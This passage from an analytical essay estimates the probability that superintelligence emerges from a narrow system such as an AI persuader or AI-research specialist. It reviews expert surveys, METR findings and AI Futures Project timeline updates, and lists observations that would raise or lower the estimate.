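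The three routes probably aren't independent. If nobody knows how to turn persuasive skill into better AI design, all three may fail together, and the total stays close to 2%. Adding routes can also mislead, as adding stages can. It's easy to list fifty routes, and if they were independent at 2% each, the total would be 64%.

The probability of reaching superintelligence by any route is a separate estimate. Clark describes four routes that Google DeepMind researchers consider: larger models with more data, a new kind of algorithm, recursive self-improvement, and many AI systems working as a group. All four raise the chance of superintelligence, but only recursive self-improvement that begins with a narrow system makes this claim more likely.

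### Soon, or from a narrow start

"Superintelligence will arrive soon" and "superintelligence will grow out of a narrow system" are separate forecasts, and evidence for the first can count against the second. The 10% estimate for programming and AI research is conditional on someone building such a system and nothing else reaching superintelligence first. If a forecaster puts the chance of both conditions holding at 30%, the narrow route has a 3% chance overall.

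If new results showed general models improving much faster than expected, the forecaster might raise the chance of superintelligence by 2030 from 20% to 50%. But a narrow system would then have less time to get there first, so the 30% might fall to 10%, and the chance of the narrow route to 1%.

The answer also depends on how strictly one reads "narrow". *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) points out that the systems of mid-2026 could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but couldn't run a medium-sized internet business by themselves. Linch takes METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI research resembles the well-defined field of mathematics more than it resembles entrepreneurship. If Linch is right, a system could become superhuman at AI research while still mediocre at much else.

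This is the best current argument for anything like a narrow start. A forecaster who accepts such a lopsided system as narrow should raise the estimate back toward 10%, or higher. But the lopsided systems we have are general models with broad knowledge, so they don't qualify under the strict reading.

### What forecasters expect

Nearly all published forecasts are about general AI. Even *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, names automated AI research as the trigger in its title. These forecasts are therefore relevant to the last column of the table and to how much time a narrow system has, but hardly to the persuader.

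Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but sixteen transcripts included technical doubts about explosive growth. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Academics described a culture that rewards skepticism, and skeptics noted that companies need to impress investors. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, so those who agreed to talk may well have been unusually interested in the subject.

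Larger surveys collect forecasts of dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, reports that 774 answers to one question gave a combined 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. The previous year's survey put that date at 2164, and a 48-year shift in one year suggests the forecast isn't very reliable.

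The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, which it defines by whether most of its panel would agree that it exists. METR (August 2025) reported forecasts on a more relevant question, whether the growth of "effective compute", which counts better software as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert put the probability at 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 8%.

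METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes both numbers look low, although METR used a different measure and covered only one company. The finding also surprised specialists. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts the most. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

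Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* less than three months later. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They estimate that METR's report implies AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that by November had been less than 4%.

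The new dates come from several methods. Extending the recent trend in research ability gives the second half of 2027, and extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The project's full model, restricted to runs that match a speed-up of 1.7, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is one of the defeaters. Someone who accepts 50% for the top-expert milestone and gives a 60% chance of no such slowdown should put the milestone at 30%, plus the chance that it is reached despite a slowdown.

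Todd (2026) gives forecasters a reason not to discount all this as hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's own forecasts were far off. He expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median estimate from over a thousand researchers was that AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

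Anyone relying on the older surveys should therefore move their dates for general AI earlier. The same correction doesn't apply to persuasion, because the large forecasting errors were in mathematics, programming and company revenue. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### Observations that would change the estimate

If an observation is five times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it multiplies the odds by five. The persuader's 1 in 1,000 would become about 1 in 200. One of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed warned that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the underlying risk. The same is true of the thresholds here, which a system could meet in ways that have little to do with the claim.

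These results would raise the estimate for a narrow start:

- A copy of a model trained to persuade leads a copy trained on noughts and crosses by at least five points on chemistry and programming tests, and the lead grows as its persuasion improves, in at least two model families.
- Of two engineering teams with equally knowledgeable AI coordinators, the one with the more persuasive coordinator gets 20% more changes past a fixed set of technical tests.
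- An AI limited to human speed and message length beats coached elite debaters by five points, and half of its effect remains six months later.
- A model trained only on code, mathematics and machine-learning papers matches the best general model at inventing new training methods.
- A self-editing agent that practices only programming improves its odds of success in other fields by the same factor for 20 rounds in a row, at a constant cost per round.
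- An automated research system beats human teams at a goal that no program can score. Clark reports that the startup Recursive has set records in training small models and speeding up chip code, but the company says its system does best when goals are measurable and quick to evaluate.

These would lower it:

- The first AI that a company prefers to its human researchers also outperforms most specialists in law, medicine and chemistry. That would be strong evidence that superintelligence is near and that it is coming from a general system.
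- General models hold first place on public tests of both persuasion and AI research until the end of 2028, despite well-funded attempts to build specialists.
- AI does all the programming at a leading laboratory for a year, and software there improves no faster than in the year before.
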